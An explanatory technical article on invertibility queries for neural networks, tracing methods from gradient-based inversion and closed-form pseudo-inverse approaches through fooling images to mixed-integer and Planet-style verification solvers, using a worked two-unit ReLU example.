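# Invertibility queries for neural networks: finding admissible inputs that produce a chosen output

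## What an invertibility query asks

An invertibility query asks whether any acceptable input makes a trained neural network produce a chosen output. Normally, an engineer might enter the recipe for a batch of concrete, and the network would predict its strength. With an invertibility query, the engineer starts with the strength and looks for a recipe. Depending on the field, people call this problem network inversion, inverse design or preimage computation. "Invertibility" is the name used in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and, more recently, of neural networks.

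A network maps each input to exactly one output, but a chosen output may come from no input, one input or infinitely many. *Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019) describes all three cases for a single layer. *A Unified Framework for Lifted Training and Inversion Approaches* (2025) classifies network inversion as usually ill-posed because a solution may not exist, may not be unique, or may change abruptly when the output changes slightly.

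### The general form

A feedforward network is a function F that takes a list of numbers x and returns another list, F(x). It consists of layers applied in sequence, with no loops. Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, write each layer as α(Wx + b), where x is the layer's input. The layer multiplies x by a matrix of weights W, adds a fixed list b, and then applies a simple function α to each entry. The function α is often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, a), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

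Whoever poses the query supplies two sets. The target set S holds the outputs they want, which may be one exact value, a range, or every output that amounts to a given class label. The admissible inputs C are the inputs they are willing to accept. The preimage of S is the set of all inputs x with F(x) in S, and the restricted preimage, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, define it, keeps only those that also lie in C. The query is then one line long:

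Is there an x in C with F(x) in S?

*Formal Analysis of Deep Binarized Neural Networks* (Narodytska, 2018) formally defined the property in this form, for a single exact output. Today's verification tools also use this form natively. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out the semantics of the field's standard query language, in which a query means "does some input make all these assertions true?" A solver returns either such an input or "unsatisfiable".

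C is the difficult part. Its conditions are usually declarative, meaning that they state what a valid input must satisfy but not how to construct one. It is easy to write down "every pixel lies between 0 and 1", but much harder to formalize "the picture looks like something a camera could have taken". Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, note that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will meet. People commonly fall back on accepting only small regions around the training examples, which suits some purposes but excludes the unfamiliar inputs that a designer may be looking for.

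### A network small enough to invert by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, so that C is the unit square. It has two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y = h1 + h2

One hidden unit outputs the difference between the larger and smaller inputs, and the other outputs zero, so y = |x1 − x2|. We can find inputs that produce a target of y = 0.6 by going through the activation patterns, each of which lists which ReLU units are on and which are off. The network is linear once the pattern is fixed, so we can solve for the inputs with school algebra.

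| h1 | h2 | Where in the square | Output there | Inputs with y = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x1 > x2 | x1 − x2 | (t + 0.6, t), with t from 0 to 0.4 |
| off | on | x2 > x1 | x2 − x1 | (t, t + 0.6), with t from 0 to 0.4 |
| off | off | x1 = x2 | 0 | none |
| on | on | nowhere | – | none |

The restricted preimage is therefore two disconnected line segments, one on each side of the diagonal. A search that finds one segment and then moves only along it will never reach the other.

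Adding the constraint x1 + x2 ≤ 1 halves the length of each segment, because the two inputs sum to 2t + 0.6 and so t can be at most 0.2. Under the tighter constraint x1 + x2 ≤ 0.5, there are no solutions, because the smallest sum on either segment is 0.6. The network and the target are unchanged, so the drop from infinitely many solutions to none is due only to C. Relaxing C can also create solutions. No point in the unit square gives y = 1.2, but (1.2, 0) does if x1 may exceed 1.

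With two hidden units there are four patterns to try. With n units there can be up to 2^n, which is the main reason the problem is hard. Zhang and colleagues use their own toy network, which assigns points of a 2 × 2 square to one of four parking lots. It has only two hidden layers of ten ReLUs each, but that allows up to about a million patterns, though many of them will correspond to no input.

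### Four tasks

The one-line query covers several jobs that differ a good deal in difficulty.

The least demanding invertibility query is to find one admissible input that produces the chosen output y. For y = 0.6, the point (0.8, 0.2) works, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it.

Proving that no admissible input produces the chosen output requires reasoning about all admissible inputs at once. If a million guesses failed to produce y = 1.2, the next one might still work. But two numbers between 0 and 1 never differ by more than 1, so no point in the square can produce 1.2.

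Sometimes the user wants several different inputs. Here (0.8, 0.2) and (0.81, 0.21) are nearly the same answer, while (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) show that the preimage has two parts. To ask for pairs like the second, the user must specify a diversity measure, a rule for measuring how different two inputs are.

Finally, the user may want a description of all the inputs that produce the target, such as the two formulas in the table. If the target is a range, say y from 0.6 to 1, the segments become two triangles that cover 16% of the square, and a full description lets the user compute that share. Zhang and colleagues likewise distinguish a yes-or-no verdict on a region from an explicit description of the preimage inside it.

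Forets and Schilling carried out two of these tasks on a tiny network trained on 100 samples of the parabola x²/20, with x between −20 and 20. They computed preimages exactly, working layer by layer from the output back to the input. The preimage of all outputs at or below zero was empty, which proves that the network's output is always positive. They also computed the preimage of outputs between 100 and 105, far above anything in the training data, and found two intervals, from −80.88 to −77.35 and from 68.46 to 71.48. These are exactly the inputs that the network maps to that range, but they are badly wrong for the parabola it was trained to imitate, where the intervals are −45.83 to −44.72 and 44.72 to 45.83. Exact preimages can also become very complex, since for k layers of n ReLUs each, the number of pieces can grow like 2^(kn).

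Rounding complicates even the easy step of checking an input. Roy and colleagues point out that many solvers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, whereas the deployed network computes with rounded ones. An input that gives 0.6 in exact arithmetic may give 0.6000001 on a machine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes how the field's annual contest now handles this. A submitted input must satisfy the input constraints exactly. The output may miss its target by up to 0.0001 without a penalty, but such a near miss does not refute another tool's claim that no input exists. The organizers previously allowed some slack on the input constraints, but found that this can make an unsolvable query solvable.

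### Robustness is the same query with a small C

Most research on verifying networks has concerned local robustness, which means that small changes to a correctly labeled input x0 do not alter its label. Let C be the set of inputs whose entries each differ from those of x0 by at most ε, and let S be the set of outputs in which a wrong class has the highest score. The network is robust at x0 exactly when the answer to the query is no.

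The running example becomes a classifier if outputs above 0.5 are labeled "far apart" and the rest "close". The input (0.5, 0.3) has y = 0.2, so its label is "close". With ε = 0.1, the largest difference anywhere in the box is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so no input in the box changes the label. With ε = 0.2, the box contains (0.7, 0.1), where y = 0.6 and the label changes to "far apart".

Ladner and colleagues report that competition organizers interpret every specification this way, as the definition of a counterexample, so a tool proves a property by showing that nothing fits the definition. Any rule of the form "whenever the input satisfies P, the output satisfies Q" can be translated the same way, with C as the set of inputs where P holds and S as the set of outputs where Q fails. Cordeiro and colleagues give an example from ACAS Xu, a benchmark of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions.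 If an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Here C covers a range of distances, angles and speeds, which is much larger than the set of inputs close to one recorded flight.

So invertibility queries differ from robustness queries in scale and purpose rather than in logic, and the ACAS Xu rule sits somewhere between the two. In an invertibility query, C is large, often the entire valid domain, and the person asking cares about the inputs themselves, as a designer does when looking for one that can be built. An engineer checking robustness hopes that no such input exists. The size of C also matters for the algorithms. Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) observe in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* that efficient verifiers depend on tight bounds on each hidden unit's values, and that these bounds become almost uninformative when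 the input is known only to be valid.

### The other meaning of "invertible"

In mathematics, an invertible function is one-to-one, meaning that no two inputs share an output. The strict definition, given in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026), also requires that the function reach every output. Cui, Bertalan and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming*, certify the one-to-one property for ReLU networks. Mixed-integer programming is optimization in which some variables must be whole numbers, and here a variable that is 0 or 1 records whether each unit is off or on. Their program searches a region for the two inputs with equal outputs that are farthest apart. If the greatest distance is zero, the network is one-to-one there. A network can have an admissible input for every target without being one-to-one, and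 it can be one-to-one without having an admissible input for every target. In the running example, every target from 0 to 1 has an admissible input, but the program could return (0, 0) and (1, 1), which both give y = 0. The function F(x) = 2x is one-to-one, but no x between 0 and 1 gives 3. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that deciding whether even a single ReLU layer is one-to-one is coNP-complete, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. Their proof builds layers from differences of two inputs, like h1 and h2. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, also use the one-to-one sense when they prove that different prompts almost surely leave a language model in different internal states. They aim to recover the exact prompt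 that somebody typed, whereas an invertibility query accepts any admissible input that produces the target.

### Who asks such queries

Materials designers are perhaps the most natural users of these queries. In *Partial Inverse Design of High-Performance Concrete Using Cooperative Neural Networks*, Nugraha, Im and Lee (2025) work with concrete mixes described by eight variables, such as cement, water, fly ash and curing age. Building standards, cost or supply may fix some of these, and the designer wants values for the rest that give a target strength. Their C fixes the given variables and keeps each of the others between its smallest and largest values in the data. A surrogate network, which imitates a slower calculation or an expensive measurement, predicts the strength. They trained a second network to fill in the free variables, and the surrogate's predictions for the completed mixes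 matched the targets with an R² of 0.84 to 0.89. That figure measures only agreement with the surrogate, because they did not make and test the concrete. Given what happened with the parabola, a designer would want a further check, such as the one in *Differentiable inverse design of short-range order in high-entropy alloys* (2026). There, a search of about 0.8 seconds finds an arrangement of atoms for which the surrogate predicts the target value, and a separate physics simulation then recomputes the property for that arrangement.

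People who debug networks want to see which inputs a class label covers. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) looked for images that classifiers of handwritten digits would assign to each digit with a probability of at least 0.9. They found such images for every digit, and most looked like random static. Kotha and colleagues consider a classifier with an extra "don't know" output. They take S to be the set of outputs where an ordinary class scores higher than "don't know", and use its preimage to check whether the network is confident only near its training data.

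Safety analysts choose a bad outcome as the target. In one of Kotha and colleagues' examples, a network controls an object moving in a room with an obstacle. S is the region the obstacle occupies, and the preimage is the set of states from which the object will hit it one step later. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, study a network that marks certain states of a robot as safe. This certificate holds if every marked state respects the safety limits and leads to another marked state. The marked states that break this rule form a preimage, so the certificate holds exactly when that preimage is empty. If it isn't empty, analysts want many violations from across the preimage, because they can learn little about its shape from a single counterexample. Retraining on these violations shortened the time to certification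 on every benchmark in the study, including one for a small racing car.

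## Inversion by gradient descent since 1986, and why its answers look like noise

The oldest general method for answering an invertibility query adapts backpropagation, the algorithm that trains the network. During training, backpropagation compares the network's output with the correct one, works backward through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. Williams (1986), in *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, kept the weights fixed and changed the input instead.

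### The update rule

Williams left out the formulas for brevity, but they follow from the description. The error is half the squared distance between the network's output F(x) and the target y*:

E(x) = ½‖F(x) − y*‖²

Each cycle moves the input a small step downhill:

x ← x − η J(x)ᵀ(F(x) − y*)

The number η sets the step size. The Jacobian J(x) is a table of how fast each output changes with each input, and backpropagation computes the whole product in one backward pass. *The Algorithm* (1995), a page from the manual of a neural network simulator developed in Stuttgart, describes a typical procedure that starts with all inputs set to the same value, repeats the cycle, and stops once the output is within a preset distance of the target.

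In the running example, y = |x1 − x2| and the target is 0.6. Suppose the search starts at (0.7, 0.5), where y = 0.2. On this side of the diagonal, y = x1 − x2, so gradient descent raises x1 and lowers x2 by equal amounts. With η = 0.25, the input moves to (0.8, 0.4), then to (0.85, 0.35). Each step halves the error, and the input converges to (0.9, 0.3). A search that starts at (0.5, 0.7) converges to (0.3, 0.9), on the other segment of solutions, so the starting point alone determines which answer the user gets.

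Williams tried the method on spelling, using a much smaller version of NETtalk, a network that converted text into speech sounds. Williams trained the smaller network on the words can, car, con, wan, war, was and won. It read three characters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one. To run it backward, Williams set a sound as the target and adjusted the letter units, typically for 50 cycles at a step size of 0.1. The letter with the highest value in each position was the guess. Williams then shifted the letters one place to the left and presented the next sound. In one run, the guesses for "was" went from "_wa" to "wos" to "as_" (the underscore is a space). The vowel changed from o to a when Williams presented the final sound.

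A real spelling has exactly one letter in each position, but the search could settle on a blend, say 0.4 of an o and 0.3 of an a. Williams picked the larger value only after the search, so the rounded spelling might not produce the target sound even though the blend did. Williams recognized that many inputs can fit one output, and suggested looking for inputs that satisfy several targets at once, or for the solution nearest to a given starting point.

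*Inversion of multilayer nets* (Linden and Kindermann, 1989) extended the method to any continuous multilayer network and warned that the result depends on the starting point. It proposed using inversion to detect features and to test how reliable a network is. *Re: Network Inversion* (Linden, 1992), a short history posted to Usenet, credits Williams with the first publication and describes the later work as independent. It also explains a practical use of inversion, which easily produces counterexamples close to the boundary between two classes. If a person labels these correctly and adds them to the training data, the boundary moves. Robotics researchers inverted networks that predict the result of an action to find the action that leads closest to a goal. Thrun, Möller and Linden used this to track targets and balance a pole on a cart.

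### When the search gets stuck

The Stuttgart recipe of starting with all inputs set to the same value fails on the running example. At (0.5, 0.5), both hidden units receive zero, so the output is 0. A ReLU's slope is undefined at zero, and software usually takes it to be 0. The computed gradient is then zero and the input never moves, even though two segments of solutions exist. Taking the slope to be 1 wouldn't help, because the two units' contributions to the gradient would cancel.

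This search gets stuck only at points exactly on the diagonal, so a tiny random nudge would free it. But if the hidden units are changed slightly, to ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.1) and ReLU(x2 − x1 − 0.1), neither switches on until the inputs differ by more than 0.1. The output is then flat across a band around the diagonal that covers 19% of the square, so almost one random start in five fails, even though the input (0.9, 0.2) still gives 0.6.

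In the original network, by contrast, the target y = 1.2 is impossible. If the search starts at (0.7, 0.5) and the program clips every input to between 0 and 1, the search ends at (1, 0), where y = 1, and stays there. In both cases, the user sees a search that stopped short of its target. The user would need a proof to tell the two cases apart, and gradient descent doesn't supply one.

Without clipping, a search for y = 0.6 that starts at (0.95, 0.85) moves toward (1.2, 0.6), which produces the right output but lies outside C.

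Networks with smooth activation functions have no corners, but as Linden noted, gradient descent can still end in a local minimum, a point where every small step makes the error worse. More recently, *A Unified Framework for Lifted Training and Inversion Approaches* treats the values inside the network as unknowns alongside the input. It proves convergence without requiring differentiable activation functions, which it describes as a first, but convergence alone doesn't show whether an admissible input exists.

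### Undoing the network one layer at a time

In 1990, Rossen, in *Closed-Form Inversion of Backpropagation Networks*, replaced the search with a formula. Take a network with one hidden layer, F(x) = σ(W2 σ(W1 x)), where σ is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. Undoing the steps in reverse order gives

x = W1⁺ σ⁻¹( W2⁺ σ⁻¹(y*) )

Here W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W. If Wx = v has several solutions, W⁺v is the shortest one. If it has none, x = W⁺v makes Wx as close to v as possible.

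Further solutions come from the null space of W1, which contains every vector n with W1 n = 0. Adding such a vector to x doesn't change W1 x, so it can't change anything later in the network either. In the running example, W1 computes x1 − x2 and x2 − x1, so its null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1). Adding these to the solution (0.8, 0.2) traces out its entire segment, from (0.6, 0) to (1, 0.4), but never reaches the segment on the other side.

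Rossen saw the null space as a way to respect practical requirements. If the first answer is unphysical, the user can define a cost and look for the null-space vector that reduces it most. The target and the intermediate values must lie between −1 and 1, or σ⁻¹ is undefined. Even if they do, the answer may not reproduce the target. Rossen considered it enough for the network to have at least as many inputs as outputs and for the rank of W1 (the number of independent directions it preserves) to be at least that of W2. The weights of the running example meet both conditions, but with S-shaped units in place of the ReLUs, the two hidden values always cancel out and the output is 0 for every input, so the formula fails for any other target. Within the allowed range, the formula is sure to work if the rank of each matrix equals its number of rows, because each layer can then produce whatever values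 the formula requires. Rossen also warned about W2's singular values, the factors by which it stretches different directions. If they differ by much more than a factor of ten, a small change in the target often pushes the calculation out of range. Linden objected that the formula ignores thresholds, the fixed numbers b that each layer adds, but subtracting b before applying the pseudo-inverse easily fixes this.

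### Asking for a particular solution

Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999), in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, wrote the admissible inputs into the problem itself:

minimize p(x), subject to F(x) = y* and a ≤ x ≤ b

The limits a and b define C, and the user chooses p to select a solution, such as the one with the smallest or largest value of some input, or the one nearest to a reference point. The smallest and largest values give a rough outline of the preimage. For y = 0.6 in the running example, the smallest x1 is 0, at (0, 0.6), and the largest is 1, at (1, 0.4). No solution has x1 between 0.4 and 0.6, but these two values don't show that gap.

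To solve such problems, they replaced each S-shaped curve with a chain of straight pieces and used a modified version of the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs. The straight pieces reduced accuracy somewhat. In one small test, the input found for a target of 0.9 actually produced about 0.909. The method can also miss the best solution, because the problem isn't convex. It was also slow, taking about 8 seconds per inversion for a network that reads 35-pixel digits, compared with 0.02 seconds for gradient descent. With 256 pixels, the simplex-based method took about 14 minutes.

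Lu and colleagues also criticized Kindermann and Linden's shortcut for finding solutions near a chosen input, which was adding a distance penalty to the output error. The minimum of the sum is a compromise between the two terms and generally misses the target output. For example, minimizing (y − 0.6)² plus 0.5 times the squared distance from (0.7, 0.5) gives y = 0.52. Minimizing the distance subject to y = 0.6 would instead give the nearest point that meets the target exactly.

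Their experiments showed that inversion can produce inputs that the network accepts but that don't resemble real data, a problem that has persisted ever since. They trained one network to identify three species of iris from four measurements. It correctly classified 100%, 93.3% and 96.7% of the test examples of the three species. They then computed 240 inputs that the network classified as the species setosa, and every one had at least one measurement close to zero, which no real iris has. They also inverted a network that read handwritten ZIP code digits from 256-pixel images. It accepted all 300 of the resulting images as digits, but a person could read none of them.

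The inversions weren't typical solutions, because Lu and colleagues had looked for ones with as much or as little ink as possible in some part of the frame. But every pixel was within its limits and every output was close to the network's output for a real digit, so limits on single pixels were not enough to define a digit.

They suggested adding inversions to the training data, much as Linden had. In a test where a network with two inputs had to learn the shape of a triangle, 40 random points plus 56 inversions produced a much better boundary than 200 random points. With two inputs, it is easy to see which inversions are wrong. *Inversion of feedforward neural networks* (Jensen, Reed and colleagues, 1999) surveyed the methods available by then, including evolutionary searches that find many solutions at once.

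### Why the answers look like noise

The explanation is mostly a matter of counting. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 × 28 pixels, so a classifier takes 784 inputs and produces 10 outputs. Inside one linear region of a ReLU network, F(x) = Ax + c, where A has 10 rows and 784 columns. Asking for an exact output y* means solving

Ax = y* − c

which is ten equations in 784 unknowns. Each independent equation removes one dimension. If there is a solution inside the region, the solutions there fill at least 774 dimensions. If the target is only a class label, the conditions are inequalities and usually remove no dimensions at all.

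The ten equations fix ten weighted sums of the pixels. A picture of a 3 also meets many other conditions: most of its pixels are background, neighboring pixels tend to match, and the dark pixels form a connected stroke. The equations require none of these, so a solution chosen without regard to them has almost no chance of looking like a digit.

Gradient descent also preserves much of its starting image. Every update is a combination of the rows of A, so within a region the search can change the image in at most ten independent directions and leaves the rest of it unchanged. In the running example, x1 + x2 is 1.2 at both the starting point (0.7, 0.5) and the solution (0.9, 0.3). A search that starts from random static therefore usually ends with an image that still looks like static.

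When the search crosses into another region, A changes and the search can move in new directions, but the first layer still limits them. Li and Short (2024), in *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography*, trained a digit classifier with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 32 and 16 ReLUs. Its first weight matrix has only 32 rows, which leaves a null space of 752 dimensions. Changing the input along these dimensions never affects the output, so the gradient has no component in them. If the starting image is static with an average of zero, about 96% of its squared length, on average, lies in the null space, and gradient descent never changes that part of the image.

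Li and Short used the null space to hide one digit in another. They split each of two images into a part that doesn't affect the network's output and a part that does, then combined the first image's no-effect part with a faint copy of the second image's other part. People see the first digit, while the network classifies the image as the second with high confidence. The solution set therefore contains clear pictures of the wrong digit, and presumably of the right one, as well as static, but a search that doesn't favor clear pictures will hardly ever find them.

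Convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image, usually have no directions that are irrelevant everywhere. Li and Short calculate that a single 3 × 3 filter typically has a null space of 108 dimensions when it shrinks the image to 26 × 26, but several filters together are unlikely to share any of it. The count of 774 dimensions within a linear region still applies to convolutional networks, but the directions differ from one region to the next.

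### Image priors and fooling images, 2013 to 2016

When large image classifiers arrived in the 2010s, researchers returned to inversion to find out what the networks had learned. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) ran 100 photographs through a close copy of AlexNet, the network that had made deep learning famous in 2012. They recorded the values at a given layer and tried to recover an image from those values alone. At the last layer, this means choosing about 155,000 numbers (227 × 227 pixels in three colors) to match 1,000, a far greater imbalance than for digits.

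They added an image prior, a penalty for not looking like a photograph. In simplified form, they minimized

‖F(x) − y*‖² / ‖y*‖² + λ₁ Σ|xᵢ|⁶ + λ₂ Σ(differences between neighboring pixels)²

The second term discourages extreme pixel values, and the third favors smooth images. Starting from random noise, they minimized the sum by gradient descent with momentum, where each step also carries over 0.9 of the previous one.

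Raising λ₂ from 0.5 to 50 made the images recognizable but increased the average error at the last layer from 5.3% to 8.5% of the typical distance between the outputs for two different photographs. Lu and colleagues had objected to this compromise. With weak smoothing, the inversions were very accurate, but Mahendran and Vedaldi report that they had "barely any resemblance to a natural image". The network and the target were the same throughout, so the change in appearance came entirely from the prior. Smoothness is also only part of what makes an image look like a photograph. Inverting the last layers for a picture of a flamingo gave several copies of the bird and its parts, at different positions and sizes.

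Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to do the inversion. It recovered the colors and rough outlines of a photograph even from the class probabilities. Such a network must fill in whatever the output doesn't determine, and it learns how from its training images. A natural-looking result is therefore not evidence that only natural images produce that output.

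In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed that classifiers can confidently assign a class to images people don't recognize. They evolved images by repeatedly making random changes and keeping those that raised the network's confidence in some class. In one version, each pixel changed independently. In the other, a small program generated the whole image from the pixel coordinates, which favors symmetry and repetition. They had hoped for recognizable pictures but mostly got static or abstract patterns.

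| How the image changed | Classifier | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel by pixel | MNIST (10 digits) | 200 | 99.99% |
| As a regular pattern | MNIST (10 digits) | 200 | 99.99% |
| Pixel by pixel | ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| As a regular pattern | ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The 21.59% figure was low largely because the search failed, rather than because a network trained on 1.3 million photographs is hard to fool with irregular images. Nguyen and colleagues also tried gradient ascent on the same network, following a 2013 method by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, and obtained mostly unrecognizable images with 99.99% confidence.

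Their explanation fits the dimension count. A classifier divides the whole input space among its classes, so the region it gives to "lion" can be vastly larger than the part that photographs of lions occupy, and points deep inside that region can get high confidence even when they are far from any photograph. They tried to fix this by adding fooling images to the training data as a separate class. For ImageNet, the median confidence of newly evolved patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. For MNIST, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference, even though fooling images made up a quarter of the training data by the end. The ImageNet improvement is limited because the retrained network had learned to recognize the general style of these patterns, and it also labeled as fooling images 64% of the recognizable pictures that people had made with the same kind of program.

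### Digit classifiers in 2026

The problem persists in newer networks. *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits* (2025) again found inputs far from the training data that a classifier labels with high confidence. Pattichis and colleagues got some of their static-like digits from two vision transformers, a more recent design that divides an image into patches. The two were ViT-tiny, a small model, and DINOv3-Base, from a family of image models introduced in 2025. After further training on MNIST, they classified 95.7% and 99.8% of the validation images correctly, respectively.

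For the transformers, they started from a random image and used a root-finding algorithm, Levenberg–Marquardt, for up to 30 steps. In its standard form, it finds each step δ by solving

(JᵀJ + μI) δ = Jᵀ(y* − F(x))

When μ is large, this is a short gradient step. When μ is small, the algorithm jumps to roughly where the target would be if the network were linear. It usually needs far fewer steps than gradient descent, but each step is still a combination of the rows of J, so the same argument about leftover noise applies. The resulting images reached the required 0.9 for the chosen digit on both transformers. Those for DINOv3, the more accurate of the two, looked even more random.

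In an earlier paper, *Understanding Neural Network Systems for Image Analysis using Vector Spaces* (2024), two of the same researchers, Pattichis and Pattichis, started their searches from training images or from the average image of a class. For simple networks, the searches produced pictures that looked like digits. For ResNet18, a deeper convolutional network, further optimization did not improve on the starting images. The two papers use different methods and mostly different networks, so comparing them isn't a controlled test, but the results are what one would expect if a search keeps most of its starting image.

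### Does the layer-by-layer method reach every solution?

Pattichis and colleagues also developed a version of Rossen's approach for deeper classifiers. The method converts the target probabilities into logits, the raw scores that the final softmax turns into probabilities. Then, for each layer from last to first, it undoes the activation function, subtracts b, applies the pseudo-inverse, and adds a random vector from the null space. It checks the result by running the network forward, and returns an error if the check fails. They tested it on networks of 1, 2 and 6 layers with SELU, an activation function that can be undone because no two inputs share an output. They state that the method "generates all possible input images" for the given class probabilities.

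This is nearly right in one sense. Running any input that produces the target forward gives a set of values at each layer. On the way back, these values differ from the pseudo-inverse's answer at each layer only by a null-space vector, so in exact arithmetic some sequence of random draws leads back to that input.

The softmax step is the exception, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Each target therefore has a line of logit vectors that produce it, and the published formula always gives the one whose logits average zero. The method can't return inputs that produce the target from logits with any other average. Choosing the constant at random as well would fix this.

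A bigger problem is that random draws may practically never produce a solution. Suppose a hidden unit in the running example outputs 0.25a instead of 0 when its input a is negative. This activation, a leaky ReLU, is invertible. The output becomes y = 0.75|x1 − x2|, so y = 0.6 whenever the inputs differ by 0.8, as at (0.9, 0.1). To invert the output layer, the method looks for hidden outputs that add up to 0.6. The pseudo-inverse gives (0.3, 0.3), and the null space adds (t, −t) for a random t. But the first layer always computes x1 − x2 and its negative, and only t = 0.5 and t = −0.5 lead back to such a pair. The probability that a random t equals either value is zero, so the method will almost always report an error, even though the solutions again form two segments.

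This trouble doesn't arise if no layer is wider than the one before and every weight matrix has full rank. The larger fully connected network of Pattichis and Pattichis, with layers of 256, 256, 128, 32 and 10 units, meets the width condition. In a network that meets both conditions, any draw works as long as the values stay within the range of the activation function.

The settings Pattichis and colleagues use in practice restrict which inputs their method finds. To keep the calculation stable, they discard small singular values, for example those below a hundredth of the largest. The pseudo-inverse then returns zero along those directions, where an exact solution would generally need some other value. They also set the standard deviation of the noise to 0.1 and scale it to the length of the pseudo-inverse's answer, so the draws cluster around the shortest solution and distant ones hardly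 ever appear. Images from the 1-layer network somewhat resembled digits, while those from deeper networks looked completely random. They attributed this to the complexity of the deeper networks, but the noise may also contribute, because inverting a 6-layer network adds noise six times and each pseudo-inverse can amplify the noise from the layers above it.

The published algorithm has no step that keeps pixels within their valid range, so it doesn't distinguish admissible images from other solutions. In the leaky example, t = 0.5 leads first to (0.4, −0.4), which lies outside the square. To reach an admissible solution, the point must then move along the diagonal by at least the length of that vector. If the noise has a standard deviation of a tenth of that length, this is a shift of at least ten standard deviations.

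The method cannot yet handle ReLU networks, because a ReLU output of zero could have come from any input at or below zero. Pattichis and colleagues are working on an extension that uses linear programming. A linear program can represent "at or below zero" directly and could also keep pixel values within limits, as Lu and colleagues did in 1999.

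## Solvers that find an input or prove there is none, from 2017

A linear program can describe a ReLU only once the unit is fixed as on or off, so a solver has to search through the activation patterns. Since 2017, researchers have built solvers that can do this without trying every pattern. These solvers are complete, meaning that given enough time, they either find an admissible input or prove that none exists.

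### Turning a network into constraints

Take one ReLU, h = max(0, a), and suppose that a always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U. Add a variable d that must be 0 or 1, and require:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ a

h ≤ U·d

h ≤ a − L·(1 − d)

If d = 1, the last line becomes h ≤ a. Together with h ≥ a, this gives h = a, so the unit is on. If d = 0, the third line becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0 and the unit is off. The second line then requires a ≤ 0. These constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly, so a mixed-integer solver can handle the whole network, with C and S as further constraints.

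In the running example, the inputs to the two hidden units are x1 − x2 and x2 − x1, which both lie between −1 and 1. Suppose the user wants y = 0.6 and also requires x1 + x2 to be at least 1.5. The full query is:

h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x1 − x2, h1 ≤ d1, h1 ≤ x1 − x2 + 1 − d1

h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ x2 − x1, h2 ≤ d2, h2 ≤ x2 − x1 + 1 − d2

h1 + h2 = 0.6, x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5

0 ≤ x1, x2 ≤ 1, and d1, d2 are 0 or 1

If h1 is on and h2 is off, then x1 − x2 = 0.6. Since x1 is at most 1, x2 is at most 0.4, and the sum can't exceed 1.4. The same argument with the inputs swapped rules out the pattern with h1 off and h2 on. If both units are off, y is 0. If both are on, x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 must be at least zero, so both are zero and y is also 0. Every pattern fails, so no admissible input exists.

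Solvers save work by first relaxing the problem, letting d take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating d then leaves three linear constraints per unit:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ U(a − L)/(U − L)

On a graph of h against a, these constraints enclose a triangle that contains the bent line of the ReLU. The relaxed query is an ordinary linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. If it has no solution, neither does the original query, but any solution it does have may be spurious. For example, x1 = x2 = 0.8 with h1 = h2 = 0.3 satisfies every relaxed constraint, although the network's real output at that point is 0.

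Tighter bounds shrink the triangles. If x1 + x2 is at least 1.5, neither input can be below 0.5, so the difference between them lies between −0.5 and 0.5. With these values as L and U, the upper edge of the triangle becomes h ≤ 0.5a + 0.25. Adding the upper bounds for the two units cancels the a terms and leaves y ≤ 0.5. This proves that the target of 0.6 is unreachable, and the solver didn't have to try any pattern.

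### Planet and Reluplex

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, built a solver called Planet around this relaxation. It accepts any set of linear constraints on the inputs and outputs. It handles ReLUs and also max-pooling units, which output the largest of their inputs and are common in image classifiers. Planet combines a linear programming solver with a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. It works as follows:

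1. Planet computes rough bounds for every unit and builds the relaxation, including the constraints of the query itself. It then minimizes and maximizes each unit's value in turn, which gives tighter bounds and smaller triangles. It repeats this until the bounds hardly change.
2. The SAT solver fixes one unit as on or off.
3. Planet passes the bounds through the network to see whether this choice settles the state of any other unit.
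4. The linear programming solver checks the partial pattern. Units that are still open keep their triangles.
5. If the linear program has no solution, Planet looks for a small group of fixed units that is enough to cause the conflict. It then adds a conflict clause, a rule that forbids this combination for the rest of the search.
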